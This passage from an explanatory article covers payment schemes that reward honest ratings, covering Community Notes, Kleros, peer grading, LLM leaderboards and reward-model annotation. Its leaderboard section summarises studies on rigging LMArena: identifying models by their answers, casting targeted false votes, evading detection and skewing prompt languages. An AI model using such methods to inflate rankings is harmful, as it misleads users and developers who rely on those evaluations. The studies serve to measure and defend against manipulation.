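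A related score, Rating Impact, determines who may write notes. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, the company said new contributors had to reach a Rating Impact of 5 by helping to identify helpful and unhelpful notes. An August 2025 copy of the scoring code still sets a minimum for how often a rater "must predict the eventual outcome".

Like peer prediction, X prevents raters from earning credit by copying an existing result. But a rater's own rating helps determine the status that X compares it with. The formula also doesn't correct for chance agreement. If 80% of the notes that reach a clear status are helpful, someone who rates every note "helpful" without reading scores 0.80, or slightly less if one of the notes is abusive. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would give her zero on average. And because X gives no extra credit for rare answers, a rater who likes a note but expects most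 others to reject it has a reason to reject it too. A forum post, *Community Notes by X*, argues that X therefore asks raters to do two contradictory things, to be honest and to predict the result.

Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs that raters had started predicting. They compared ratings before and after Rating Impact arrived in September 2022, and used the scale of viewpoints to divide raters into a majority and a minority. The minority's share fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and its members moved towards the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between sharing a note's viewpoint and rating it highly fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

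One would expect this if raters had begun to vote with the consensus they anticipated, but there are other explanations. X relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about the same time, and the company changed owners that October. The weaker correlation could also mean that raters had become less partisan, which X would welcome. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes a statement from X that the new requirement had greatly improved the average quality of notes. The requirement could have both improved the notes and led raters to vote with the expected consensus, since a rule that discourages careless contributors may also discourage dissenting ones.

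Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings the model predicts accurately from their usual generosity and viewpoint, so a rater who consistently holds a minority view would keep her influence. On a year of data, this lowered the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28%, but the average error by only 6%. A rater could gain weight by always giving the rating the model predicts for her, so the method doesn't reward honesty.

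Contributors have little else to gain. X reported about 1.3 million contributors in November 2025, but *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by the research organisation ISD, found that activity had been flat for two years. ISD suspects that the incentives are too weak, because contributors rarely see their work make a difference.

### How Kleros pays its jurors

Since 2018, Kleros has settled disputes, often about online contracts and lists, by a vote of anonymous jurors. People deposit tokens to be considered as jurors, and a larger deposit gives them a better chance of selection. Jurors who vote for the winning side share the fees and the deposits that the other jurors lose.

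Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox the Rawlsian Veil of Ignorance and Blockchain Arbitration* (2023) gives an example with five jurors, three of whom rule for one party and two for the other. Suppose the parties pay a fee of €10 per juror and each juror risks a €30 deposit. The two in the minority lose their deposits, and the three in the majority each receive €20 from those deposits and €16.67 in fees. As in the hotel vote, if four jurors split evenly, the fifth is always on the winning side.

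Appeals weaken this effect. A larger jury hears each appeal, and the final round determines who gets paid in all the earlier ones, so a first-round juror's payment may depend on a vote she had no part in. Kleros argues that this also discourages copying. If most jurors in her round choose an answer that she expects a later jury to overturn, she gains by dissenting, because she will collect their deposits. This argument holds only if somebody appeals. Discouraging copying matters because most Kleros courts don't hide votes. According to Kleros' documentation in May 2026, only its General Court on the Gnosis blockchain and its Spanish General Court do.

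Kleros ties jurors' voting power to their deposits instead of checking their identities, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting the same tokens between several accounts. An attacker with enough money can still buy more votes.

Kleros pays jurors for agreeing with the outcome, which is output agreement with a crowd instead of a single peer. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) notes that the system pays jurors to think about what the other jurors will say. Peer prediction does this too, but it adjusts the payments so that an honest report is the best response even when the honest answer is unusual.

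When one answer usually wins, jurors can profit by voting for it without reading the case. In the Kleros court that decides who belongs on a register of real people, "reject" wins about 85% of the time. A juror who always votes to reject makes money unless a wrong vote costs at least 5.7 times what a right one earns. If "reject" won 95% of the time, a wrong vote would have to cost 19 times what a right one earns. Kleros could set the deposits that high, but an honest juror would lose the same amount for a single mistake.

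Kleros has considered borrowing from peer prediction to fix this. Jurors would also predict how the others will vote, and a losing juror would pay a smaller penalty if the others had expected strong support for her answer. In Kleros' example, an honest juror would lose nearly her whole deposit in about 1% of cases, whereas under the current rule she loses all of it in 5%. The deposit would have to be slightly larger. As of September 2024, the code for the second version of the court, *DisputeKitClassic* by unknownunknown1 and jaybuidl, still used the old rule, with an equal split between the votes that match the outcome.

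### Grading the graders

In classrooms, unlike on booking sites or in online courts, an instructor can grade the same work as the students, so researchers can compare their marks with hers. Burrell and Schoenebeck used this to test measurement integrity, or whether a mechanism's payments reflect the quality of each person's reports.

Researchers simulated classes of 500 students in which four classmates marked each assignment from 0 to 10. The students differed in effort and in whether they tended to mark too high or too low, but all of them reported honestly. The researchers then checked whether students whose marks were closer to the true grades received higher payments.

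The best method, also one of the simplest, penalises a student by the squared difference between her mark and the average of all four marks, including her own. As the number of assignments grew, these penalties tracked students' real errors almost perfectly. Most peer prediction mechanisms did much worse, often worse than plain output agreement. Without major changes, Kong's determinant mechanism would have given every student a score of zero, because each student marks too few assignments for an eleven-point scale.

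Results on real marks from an algorithms course at Northwestern University were noisier, but the same five methods performed best. The data covered four semesters, each with 49 to 94 students. Some of the "true" grades came from an algorithm that used the students' own marks, which may have favoured methods based on averages.

The simple method is easy to exploit, however. If three students give an essay 6 and the fourth gives it 10, the fourth student's own grade raises the average to 7, so her error counts as 3 points instead of 4. Students can also improve their scores by hedging, which means averaging their real judgment with the expected class mean. In another simulation, with 100 students, Burrell and Schoenebeck had one honest student switch to a dishonest strategy and measured how far she moved up the ranking. Hedging reliably moved her up under the simple method. If all four markers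 hedge, a perfect essay can no longer get a 10.

The best compromise combined peer prediction with a statistical model that estimates each student's bias and reliability. It rewards shared information, measured in nearly the same way as Kong and Schoenebeck's mutual information. No dishonest strategy in the simulation improved a student's average rank under this method, and its rewards reflected quality better than those of output agreement in most of the simulated tests. However, the instructor needs a reasonable model of how students mark.

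These simulations don't show how students would respond to the payments. Radanovic and colleagues tested this in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL in Lausanne by giving students extra credit for marking quizzes. Students whose credit came from an early version of the Peer Truth Serum marked more accurately than those under simpler rules. As Burrell and Schoenebeck point out, the experiment can't show whether this was because they made more effort or because they were less strategic.

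### Votes that rank language models

Public comparison sites rank language models by popular vote. On the best known, Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a visitor writes a prompt and gets answers from two models chosen by the site. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model.

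Visitors use the models for free but are not paid to vote, so most have little reason to lie or to read carefully. Careless votes can change the rankings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) cites a study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

A company whose model is on the list has much more at stake, since the rankings affect sales and funding. To cheat, it has to know which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes classifiers that could identify most models about 95% of the time with well-chosen prompts. In simulations based on Arena's records, it took 3,127 false votes to raise the fifth-ranked model to first place. The attacker also had to send about 206,000 prompts, because the site seldom picked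 the target model to answer. Raising a model near the bottom by four places took only 381 votes.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) shows that an attacker can promote a model even by voting between two of its rivals, because the site estimates all the scores together. In a test on about 1.7 million real votes, an attacker who voted on every pair could raise a model's rank with hundreds of rigged votes.

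The top places on a leaderboard can be very close. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing the three most influential of 57,477 votes changed the leading model. An outsider couldn't go back and change those votes. Reversing an order clearly enough that the models' margins of error no longer overlapped took about 13 times as many changes, on average across their datasets.

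Arena's defences include logins, limits on how often each account can vote and bot detection. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* also tested catching cheats by comparing each account's votes with the preferences of ordinary users. This worked against attackers who voted at random when their own model wasn't involved, but attackers who followed the public ranking in those cases escaped detection. The site could publish a slightly false ranking to trap them, but this would mislead everyone else. *3D Arena* (2025), a site that compares computer-generated 3D objects, similarly compares votes with the community's consensus and flagged 31 of its 8,096 users.

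These tests compare voters with the crowd to exclude some of them, and they don't reward honest votes. No published study appears to have scored arena voters with peer prediction. This would be hard to do on the current sites because each visitor writes her own prompt and nobody else judges the same two answers. A site would have to show some pairs of answers to several people. Any reward would also have to be worth more to a dishonest voter than raising a model's ranking.

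Even a perfect reward for honest voting would not stop someone from manipulating a ranking through the choice of prompts. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added votes to a set of about 100,000 from LMArena by copying real votes on prompts in a single language. When they did this with Hungarian prompts, one model rose from 33rd place to 18th. An attacker could do the same on a live site by writing prompts in a language that his model handles well and voting honestly on the answers, without knowing which model wrote which. Fleisig and colleagues didn't try this on a live ranking, and they expect that LMArena's main list, with more than five million votes, would take proportionally more effort to move. They suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight.

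## Eliciting comparisons for reward models

A laboratory that buys comparisons to train a reward model has more control than a site like Chatbot Arena. It chooses the prompts, generates the responses and decides which annotator sees which pair, so it can arrange the work to score annotators' votes against one another.

### Why comparisons are not separate tasks

Suppose Ana now works as an annotator for such a laboratory. The laboratory has three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C, and asks each annotator which of two is better. If A beats B and B beats C, then A probably beats C. The comparisons are therefore linked, but the multi-task mechanisms assume that votes on one task reveal nothing about any other.

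In the simplest case, every quality ranking of the three responses is equally likely, and annotators never make mistakes. If Ana prefers A to B, Ben will prefer A to C with probability 2/3, even though he is judging a different pair. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would deduct that agreement as if it were chance. Ana would then earn 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 points on average for an honest vote, instead of the 0.50 she would earn if the second pair came from an unrelated prompt. Ana still does better by voting honestly in this example, but the original proof no longer guarantees it. Kong's determinant rule has a similar problem, because it multiplies the results from two sets of tasks and needs those sets to be independent.

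The laboratory could avoid the link by using an unrelated prompt for the deduction. But at least two annotators would then have to judge every pair.

### The bonus-penalty mechanism

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, make use of the link instead. Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Carla compares C with A. Each vote counts as +1 if the annotator prefers the first response named and −1 if she prefers the second. Ana earns

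(Ana's vote × Ben's vote) − (Ana's vote × Carla's vote).

Each product is +1 if the two votes match and −1 if they differ, so Ana gains by matching Ben and loses by matching Carla.

| Ben prefers | Carla prefers | Ana earns by choosing A | Ana earns by choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to B | A to C | +2 | −2 |
| B to C | C to A | −2 | +2 |
| C to B | C to A | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | A to C | 0 | 0 |

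In the first row, the other two votes put A above C and C above B, which implies that A is better than B. Ana gains two points if she agrees. If she disagrees, the three votes form a cycle and she loses two points. In the last two rows, C beats both A and B or loses to both, so the votes on C don't show which of the two is better, and Ana gets no points.

Suppose A is better than B and nobody makes mistakes. C is then equally likely to be the best, the middle or the worst response. It beats B with probability 2/3 and beats A with probability 1/3, so Ben's vote averages +1/3 and Carla's averages −1/3. On average, Ana earns 2/3 of a point by choosing A and loses 2/3 of a point by choosing B. If she always chooses the first response without reading, she is right half the time and averages zero.

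Suppose each vote is right only 80% of the time. A vote matches the truth 60 percentage points more often than it contradicts it, so both products are multiplied by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. An honest vote earns 0.24 on average, a dishonest one −0.24, and a vote cast without reading still earns zero. If reading the two responses costs Ana 50 cents' worth of effort, the laboratory has to pay at least 0.50/0.24, or about €2.08, per point. It can add two points to every payment so that nobody owes money. An honest annotator then receives about €4.67 per comparison on average, and one who doesn't read receives about €4.17. The laboratory can also score Ana against several pairs of peers and average the results, which makes her pay vary less.

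### Why the third response reveals a lie

Honesty pays because Ben's vote is more likely than Carla's to match Ana's honest vote, whichever way she votes. Chen, Feng and Yu call this *uniform dominance*:

Pr(Ben votes +1 | Ana sees +1) > Pr(Carla votes +1 | Ana sees +1),

Pr(Ben votes −1 | Ana sees −1) > Pr(Carla votes −1 | Ana sees −1).

With votes that are right 80% of the time, the two probabilities on each line are 56% and 44%.

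They derive uniform dominance from *strong stochastic transitivity*, a standard assumption about noisy comparisons. If X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X must beat Z more reliably than either of those:

Pr(X beats Z) > max{Pr(X beats Y), Pr(Y beats Z)}.

The Bradley–Terry model behind most reward models has this property. If X scores one point higher than Y, and Y scores one point higher than Z, then X beats Y 73% of the time, Y beats Z 73% of the time, and X beats Z 88% of the time.

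To see how the proof works, fix the true quality of the responses and let Q(X, Y) be the probability that X beats Y minus the probability that Y beats X. Suppose A is better than B. There are three places where C could fall:

- If C is the worst, it loses to A more reliably than it loses to B, so Q(C, B) > Q(C, A).
- If C is in the middle, it usually beats B and usually loses to A, so Q(C, B) is positive and Q(C, A) is negative.
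- If C is the best, it beats B more reliably than it beats A, so again Q(C, B) > Q(C, A).

If B is better than A, the inequality reverses, but so does the sign of Q(A, B). In every case, therefore,

Q(A, B) × Q(C, B) > Q(A, B) × Q(C, A).

Ana doesn't know the true qualities, so she has to average over them. After she sees that A is better, the chance that Ben prefers C to B is ½(1 + E[Q(A, B) × Q(C, B)]), where E is the average. The chance that Carla prefers C to A is the same expression with Q(C, A) in place of Q(C, B), so it is lower. This assumes that the responses are alike before anyone reads them, and that annotators judge by the same standard and differ only through random error.

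Next, suppose all the annotators share some other strategy. Ana's best vote is then the one that an annotator with her opinion is more likely to cast than an annotator with the opposite opinion. If the strategy involves any randomness, Ana must be indifferent between her two votes, which happens only if nobody's vote depends on their own opinion. Ben's and Carla's votes then match Ana's equally often, so she averages zero. The only other possibility is that everyone chooses the response they think is worse, which is relabelling and pays the same as honesty. Chen, Feng and Yu don't rule out better-paid equilibria in which annotators use different strategies, though these would be hard to coordinate.

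They also prove that this is essentially the only payment based on the three votes that makes honesty strictly best whenever uniform dominance holds. Any other payment that does so differs only by a positive multiplier, an added amount that depends only on Ben's and Carla's votes, or both.

### When the best and worst are hard to compare

Ordinary transitivity is not enough to make honest reports score best. Suppose annotators choose the better of two responses adjacent in quality 90% of the time, but order the best and the worst correctly only 60% of the time, perhaps because the two take very different approaches. The better response still wins each comparison more often than not. But after preferring A to B, Ana should think Ben has a 45% chance of preferring C to B and Carla a 55% chance of preferring C to A. She then loses 0.21 points on average if she reports honestly and gains 0.21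 if she lies.

Honest annotators can produce cycles by mistake, so a few cycles in the votes don't show that this is happening. Three honest annotators who are each right 80% of the time produce a cycle 16% of the time. Cycles still matter for training. *Taming the Judge*, a 2025 paper on AI judges, found that removing cycles from the judges' preferences made training more stable and improved the resulting model.

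### Sushi and pop music

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the payments on existing data from people who had not been rewarded this way. In one dataset, 5,000 people in Japan had ranked ten kinds of sushi. To get a group with similar tastes, the researchers began with 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the Kanto region or Shizuoka and had spent more than five minutes on their rankings. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two peers, read the three comparisons off the rankings and calculated her payment. They did this 100 times and took the average.

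The women averaged 0.137 points, about what the earlier calculation would give if each vote were right 73% of the time. About 76% of them had a positive average, compared with half when the researchers replaced everyone's votes with random ones. Replacing only one woman's votes also tended to lower her payment. The selection made little difference, since all 5,000 people averaged 0.138 points and 79% of them had a positive average.

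In the selected group, the majority preferences were transitive for every set of three kinds of sushi, but only 69% of the sets met the strong version of the condition. The payments therefore seem to work despite some violations. But the test compared people's real preferences only with random votes, so it doesn't show what annotators would do if they were trying to earn more.

The same payment can work wherever an agent is more likely to agree with one peer than with another. On the music site Last.fm, friends tend to listen to the same artists. Chen, Feng and Yu scored whether each of 1,892 users listened to a given artist, with a bonus for matching a friend and a penalty for matching a non-friend. For Lady Gaga, whom 32% of users listened to, the average payment was 0.37 and 76% of users had a positive payment. Random answers averaged about zero. Results were weaker for the Beatles, with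 an average of 0.14 and 69% of users above zero, and the payments also worked less well for less popular artists.

Two strangers with many friends in common may agree with each other more than either does with a particular friend. For such cases, Chen, Feng and Yu suggest comparing a user with the majority of her friends.

### Scoring whole rankings

An annotator who has read several responses can rank them all. For this task, the same three researchers and Grant Schoenebeck designed a simpler payment, in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*. For each pair of responses, Ana gains a point if a peer puts them in the same order and loses a point if the peer doesn't. With M responses, her score against one peer is

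M(M − 1)/2 − 2d,

where d is the number of pairs that the two of them order differently, known as the Kendall tau distance. If Ana ranks the responses A, B, C and Ben ranks them A, C, B, they agree about two pairs and disagree about one, so Ana scores +1. In the full version of the mechanism, she receives the sum of her scores against all her peers.

This is output agreement applied to every pair. Output agreement failed for the well-regarded hotel because Ana expected Ben to have a good stay even after she had a bad one. She has no such expectation about two responses to the same prompt, because before she reads them, each is equally likely to be better. Once she prefers A, she should expect Ben to prefer it too.

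The formal condition is *stochastic order consistency*. If A is better than B, any set of private impressions that puts A above B must be at least as likely as the same set with the impressions of A and B swapped. For instance, an annotator must be at least as likely to think A, B and C deserve 8, 5 and 6 out of ten as to think they deserve 5, 8 and 6. The responses must again be alike before anyone reads them, but some annotators may be more accurate than others. Several standard ranking models meet the condition, including one that gives the Bradley–Terry probabilities for each pair.

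The condition must hold given everything Ana noticed, including how close she found the decision. In the essay example from Frongillo and colleagues, graders with borderline impressions changed their reports, and the dividing line began to drift. If response quality and annotators' errors follow the same distributions as in that example, Ana still puts the chance that Ben agrees with her at 51% when her impressions of two responses differ by only 0.1, and at 72% when they differ by 2. The dividing line between two responses is a difference of zero, and zero was also the only dividing line that was an equilibrium for the essays. If all annotators lean slightly towards whichever response they see first, the laboratory can shuffle the order so that the lean favours each response equally often. The reward for getting a near-tie right is still tiny, so Ana has little reason to study one closely.

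### Sorting a dishonest ranking

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is stochastically dominant, meaning that if Ana's peers are honest, no other ranking gives her a better chance of reaching any given score. Their proof uses bubble sort, which orders a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours. Suppose Ana's honest ranking is A, B, C, but she considers reporting C, A, B. Swapping C and A gives A, C, B, then swapping C and B gives A, B, C.

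Because C and A are neighbours, swapping them changes only how Ana compares those two responses. Let L be the number of peers who put A above C minus the number who put C above A. If everything else about the peers' impressions stays fixed, Ana's score is

- a base amount minus L if she puts C above A,
- the same base amount plus L if she puts A above C.

Since Ana prefers A, order consistency implies that L is at least as likely to be +4, for instance, as −4. If she puts A above C, she is at least as likely to score four points above the base as four points below it. Putting C above A reverses those two probabilities. The swap therefore can't reduce her chance of reaching any particular score. The same is true of every later swap, so her honest ranking is at least as good as the one she started with.

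### Shorter reports and partial overlap

Annotators don't have to submit a complete ranking. The laboratory can ask Ana for her three favourites out of ten responses and count only the comparisons between a response she chose and one she didn't. If her peer also chooses three, her score works out as

10 × (number of favourites in common) − 9.

She earns 11 points for two favourites in common and loses 9 for none. If she chooses at random, she averages 0.9 favourites in common, so her average score is zero. With the set sizes fixed, this is a rescaled version of the enforced agreement mechanism in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. The laboratory can also ask for several tiers, such as two excellent responses, three acceptable ones and five poor ones. The guarantee still holds if the laboratory fixes the size of each tier in advance.

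If there are too many responses for one person to read, each annotator can rank only some of them. The laboratory then has to score Ana against a single random peer, using only the pairs that both of them ranked. Adding up her scores against several peers could give her a reason to lie.

For example, suppose Ana ranks three responses and honestly prefers A to B to C. Ben has compared only A with B, Carla only A with C, and Dan only B with C. Ben and Carla are always right, while Dan guesses. Suppose each pair on which a possible true order differs from Ana's halves the probability of that order. The chance that all three peers contradict her is then 7% if she is honest and 5% if she reports B, A, C. Honesty still gives her the higher average score, but she would lie if the laboratory dismissed everyone with the lowest possible total. If she is scored against one random peer instead, her score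 is either +1 or −1, and honesty gives her the best chance of +1.

Every pair that Ana ranks must have some chance of counting, so at least one possible peer must have ranked it too. The laboratory should draw the peer after collecting the reports, so that Ana can't tailor her ranking to a particular person.

### Simulations and more sushi

Chen and colleagues simulated groups of 25 agents who each ranked 30 items. As the proof predicts, an honest agent had a better distribution of scores than one who ranked at random, reversed her ranking, submitted a fixed list or made some random swaps in her honest ranking. The agent who made random swaps came closest to the honest one.

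The researchers repeated the test with groups of 25 real rankings from the sushi data. People's original rankings generally scored best, but not at every threshold, and tastes in sushi may not satisfy order consistency. One person's average score fell as the researchers made more random swaps in her ranking, up to 45.

A laboratory might also want to use the scores to identify its best annotators. In the simulations, Chen and colleagues therefore measured how sensitive the score was, this time to noise in an agent's judgments instead of to her effort. As the number of items grew, the Kendall tau score was more sensitive than any of the methods they compared it with, including enforced agreement, Kong's determinant and a version of the bonus-penalty payment that treated the pairs as independent tasks.

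### What shuffling can and can't prevent

If all the annotators see the responses in the same order, they can agree about every pair by ranking them from top to bottom without reading them. With three responses, each annotator would earn three points per peer, the highest possible score. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling the responses separately for each annotator and rephrasing them. Rankings based on position then agree only by chance and score zero on average. Chen and colleagues prove that if annotators can't coordinate on positions or labels, honesty scores higher than any other combination of strategies except reversing every ranking, which scores the same.

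Shuffling the responses doesn't hide their length, so if everyone ranks by length, they again agree about every pair and earn one point for each. Annotators who read carefully and get each comparison right 80% of the time earn 0.36 points per pair. The bonus-penalty mechanism has the same weakness, because preferences based on length are perfectly transitive. Annotators who choose the longer response earn 0.67 points on average and careful ones earn 0.24, so annotators who ignore the content earn nearly three times as much under either mechanism.

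Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown raised this objection to peer prediction in general, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism doesn't overcome it. Their example is a group that ranks peer reviews by the authors' institutions.

Rephrasing the responses could make them similar in length, but annotators would then judge different texts from the ones used to train the reward model. A laboratory could instead generate responses of similar length. Annotators might still coordinate on formatting, tone or a confident opening sentence, and the laboratory is unlikely to think of every such feature.

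### Choosing between the two mechanisms

| | Bonus-penalty | Kendall tau |
|---|---|---|
| What Ana submits | One comparison | A ranking, a set of favourites or tiers |
| Who scores her | Two peers who compared a third response with each of hers | Peers who ranked some of the same responses |
| Must two people judge the same pair? | No | Yes |
| Main assumption | Strong stochastic transitivity | Stochastic order consistency |
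| Annotators | Equally accurate | May differ in accuracy |
| If peers are honest | Honesty has the highest average | Honesty is stochastically dominant |
| If everyone follows the same uninformative rule | Zero on average | Up to the maximum, unless shuffling breaks the rule |

The last row assumes that annotators base their votes on neither the content nor any visible feature of the responses.

Both mechanisms assume that annotators largely want the same thing from a response. Chen, Feng and Yu expect this assumption to be reasonable when annotators judge the quality of language model outputs, but not when they give political opinions, where an annotator may do best to misreport if both her peers belong to an opposing camp. Differences in accuracy alone are probably less serious. In the simple example with three responses, annotators would still do best to report honestly if Ben were right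 90% of the time and Carla only 60%, although the general proof doesn't cover this case.

Order consistency is the more demanding assumption about annotators' impressions. It can fail while strong transitivity holds, for example if annotators occasionally make wild misjudgments. One huge error may then be more likely than two fairly large ones, so impressions in the wrong order can be more likely than the same impressions in the right order. Chen and colleagues also prove that if their assumption fails anywhere, they can construct a situation in which Ana does best to lie under any sensible fixed rule that compares her ranking only with a peer's.

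### Collecting real preference data

Some preference datasets already have several annotators per pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) studies reward models trained on two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains models to handle sensitive information, also uses several annotators for each prompt, but they compare only two responses.

With only two responses per prompt, the Kendall tau mechanism adds a point if two annotators prefer the same response and deducts one if they don't. The laboratory could add this to an existing project with little more than shuffling and a change in pay. To use the bonus-penalty mechanism, it would need a third response to each prompt and comparisons between that response and the first two.

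The third response costs little to generate, but the additional judgments are expensive. Chen, Feng and Yu's general construction needs up to six times as many comparisons as the laboratory planned, because it includes every pair of responses in both orders. If the laboratory shuffles the order, three comparisons per prompt should be enough, with each annotator scored against the other two. A budget for 30,000 comparisons would then cover 10,000 prompts, compared with 15,000 if each prompt had two responses and two annotators, and 30,000 if each had a single ordinary vote. The additional votes also help train the reward model, but probably less than votes on new prompts would.

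Annotators would also have to choose a winner every time, since the main guarantees of both mechanisms don't cover ties. If annotators can talk to one another, shuffling won't stop them from agreeing to choose the longer response.

No published study appears to have trained a reward model on comparisons from annotators paid by either mechanism. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan outline another method for eliciting such comparisons, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which takes annotators' effort into account as well as their honesty. They hoped to prove its guarantees but had not yet done so when they presented it.

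The closest experiment with real payments scored annotators against an answer key. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recruited 90 annotators on Prolific and mixed check questions with seven ordinary comparisons of model responses. Annotators earned a bonus if they got all the check questions right. Some checks were artificial, and others were real comparisons on which an existing reward model was more than 99.99% certain. The real comparisons distinguished careful annotators better, but such obvious cases can't show whether an annotator also reads carefully when two responses are close.

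A laboratory could test whether peer scoring is worth its cost by spending equal amounts on two sets of comparisons, one with flat pay and one with peer scoring, and training a reward model on each. The flat-pay set would cover more prompts, so peer scoring would have to improve the votes enough to make up for covering fewer.

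## Annotator effort, honest disagreement and influence on the model

Suppose most annotators prefer the first of two responses, but Ana votes for the second. She may not have read them, she may have read them carefully and honestly preferred the second, or she may agree with the majority but want the finished model to write more answers like the second. The dataset records the same click in each case, but the laboratory needs to respond to each case differently. It can pay a careless annotator to read, but the same payment may push an honest one to vote with the majority, and it may be too small to matter to someone with a stake in what the model says.

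### Golden questions

A golden question is a comparison whose answer the employer already knows, hidden among the ordinary ones. It is a form of spot-checking, so Ana does best to work carefully even if all the other annotators are careless. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* argues that such questions need clear answers and must look like the rest of the work. A wrong vote on a debatable question may be an honest one, and annotators who can recognise the checks can work carefully only on those.

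In the paper's experiment on Prolific, 45 annotators got two real comparisons as checks, and another 45 got the same comparisons with an added instruction to select a particular response. In the first group, those who passed both checks chose the expected response in 92.2% of the ordinary comparisons, against 81.1% for those who failed. In the second group, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%, so the real comparisons were somewhat better at identifying careful people. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus for passing made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it. Two checks are also very few, since a person who clicks at random passes both a quarter of the time. The paper recommends a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred.

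Peer scoring needs no known answers and can use every comparison that two people have judged, including close ones. But it rewards careful work only if enough of the peers are careful too.

### How many checks an employer needs

Checking an annotator's votes on close comparisons reveals little about effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who reads some of the pairs and flips a coin for the rest. Suppose 70% of people prefer the same response in each pair, and an expert has the same 70% chance of preferring it. A careful annotator agrees with the expert 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and one who flips a coin for a fifth of the pairs agrees 56.4% of the time. The employer would have to check nearly 4,000 comparisons before that difference reached two standard errors. Checking against a single peer instead of the expert would be no more informative.

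Real datasets also contain some clear cases, which help. Even so, Liu and colleagues estimate that for three of the four datasets they examined, an employer would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator, even with an ideal test. They point out that an employer who could afford this many expert judgments could hire the experts to annotate instead, but would then have to check their work.

They suggest showing annotators some pairs twice. If a careful annotator contradicts herself 5% of the time, one who skips a fifth of the pairs contradicts herself 14% of the time, and about 60 repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart by the same standard. The test works even if nobody else shares an annotator's tastes, but it misses careless annotators who are consistent, such as someone who always chooses the longer response.

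### A bonus for passing

The employer can pay a bonus to everyone who passes a test, or pay more for each correct answer. A longer test measures effort more accurately. If annotators' effort were fixed, a good annotator's chance of failing would fall exponentially with the number of questions. But annotators adjust their effort to the test. When the test is more accurate, Ana needs a smaller safety margin above the pass mark, so she can be less careful.

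*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* shows that if the employer adjusts the pass mark to keep an annotator's effort up, her safety margin shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the number of checks. Her chance of failing then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 checks to 400 cuts that chance by a factor of about 2.3.

These failures cost the employer money, because annotators who dislike risk want compensation for it. Liu and colleagues measure how far the employer's results fall short of what he could achieve if he observed effort directly. With a pass-or-fail bonus, this shortfall also shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). If pay rises steadily with the share of correct answers, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the fastest rate of any contract. This favours paying annotators their average peer score over giving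 a bonus to those above a threshold, although a threshold gives the employer clearer control over how much effort annotators choose.

### Annotators who copy a model's answer

An annotator can also pass many of these checks by asking a chatbot. If a reward model predicts with near certainty which response people prefer, a chatbot will probably pick that response too.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers from language models. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using language models for open-ended questions. The surveyed researchers mostly recognised such answers by their style or by how quickly they arrived. A vote has no writing style, so employers are left with precautions such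 as those in *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026). That study told annotators not to use AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged people who copied the text, but it concedes that no protocol can rule out AI use completely.

Copying breaks peer scoring because annotators who ask the same model agree without reading anything. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adjust the scores for this. The laboratory asks a model to judge the same pairs. Ana still gains a point when she and Ben agree on a pair, and loses one when her vote on that pair matches his vote on a second pair. But the second pair must now be one on which the model gave the same answer as on the first.

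For example, suppose an annotator who reads the responses identifies the better one 80% of the time. The model is also right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the annotator's. The better response is equally likely to come first or second, and the model always gives the same answer if asked again.

| | Ordinary chance correction | Adjusted for the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators read | 0.18 | 0.12 |
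| One reads, one copies | 0.18 | 0 |
| Both copy | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the ordinary rule, Ana earns as much by copying the model as by reading when Ben reads, and much more when they both copy. Under the adjusted rule, copying earns nothing. On pairs where the model chose the first response, an annotator who copies always votes "first", so her vote matches Ben's equally often on any two such pairs. Annotators who read still earn something because they notice things the model misses.

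Real models don't always repeat their answers. If each run gives the model's usual answer only 90% of the time, two copiers who use separate runs earn 0.12 under the adjusted rule, compared with 0.14 for two readers. The laboratory would have to pay more than €21 per point for that difference to cover 50 cents of reading effort.

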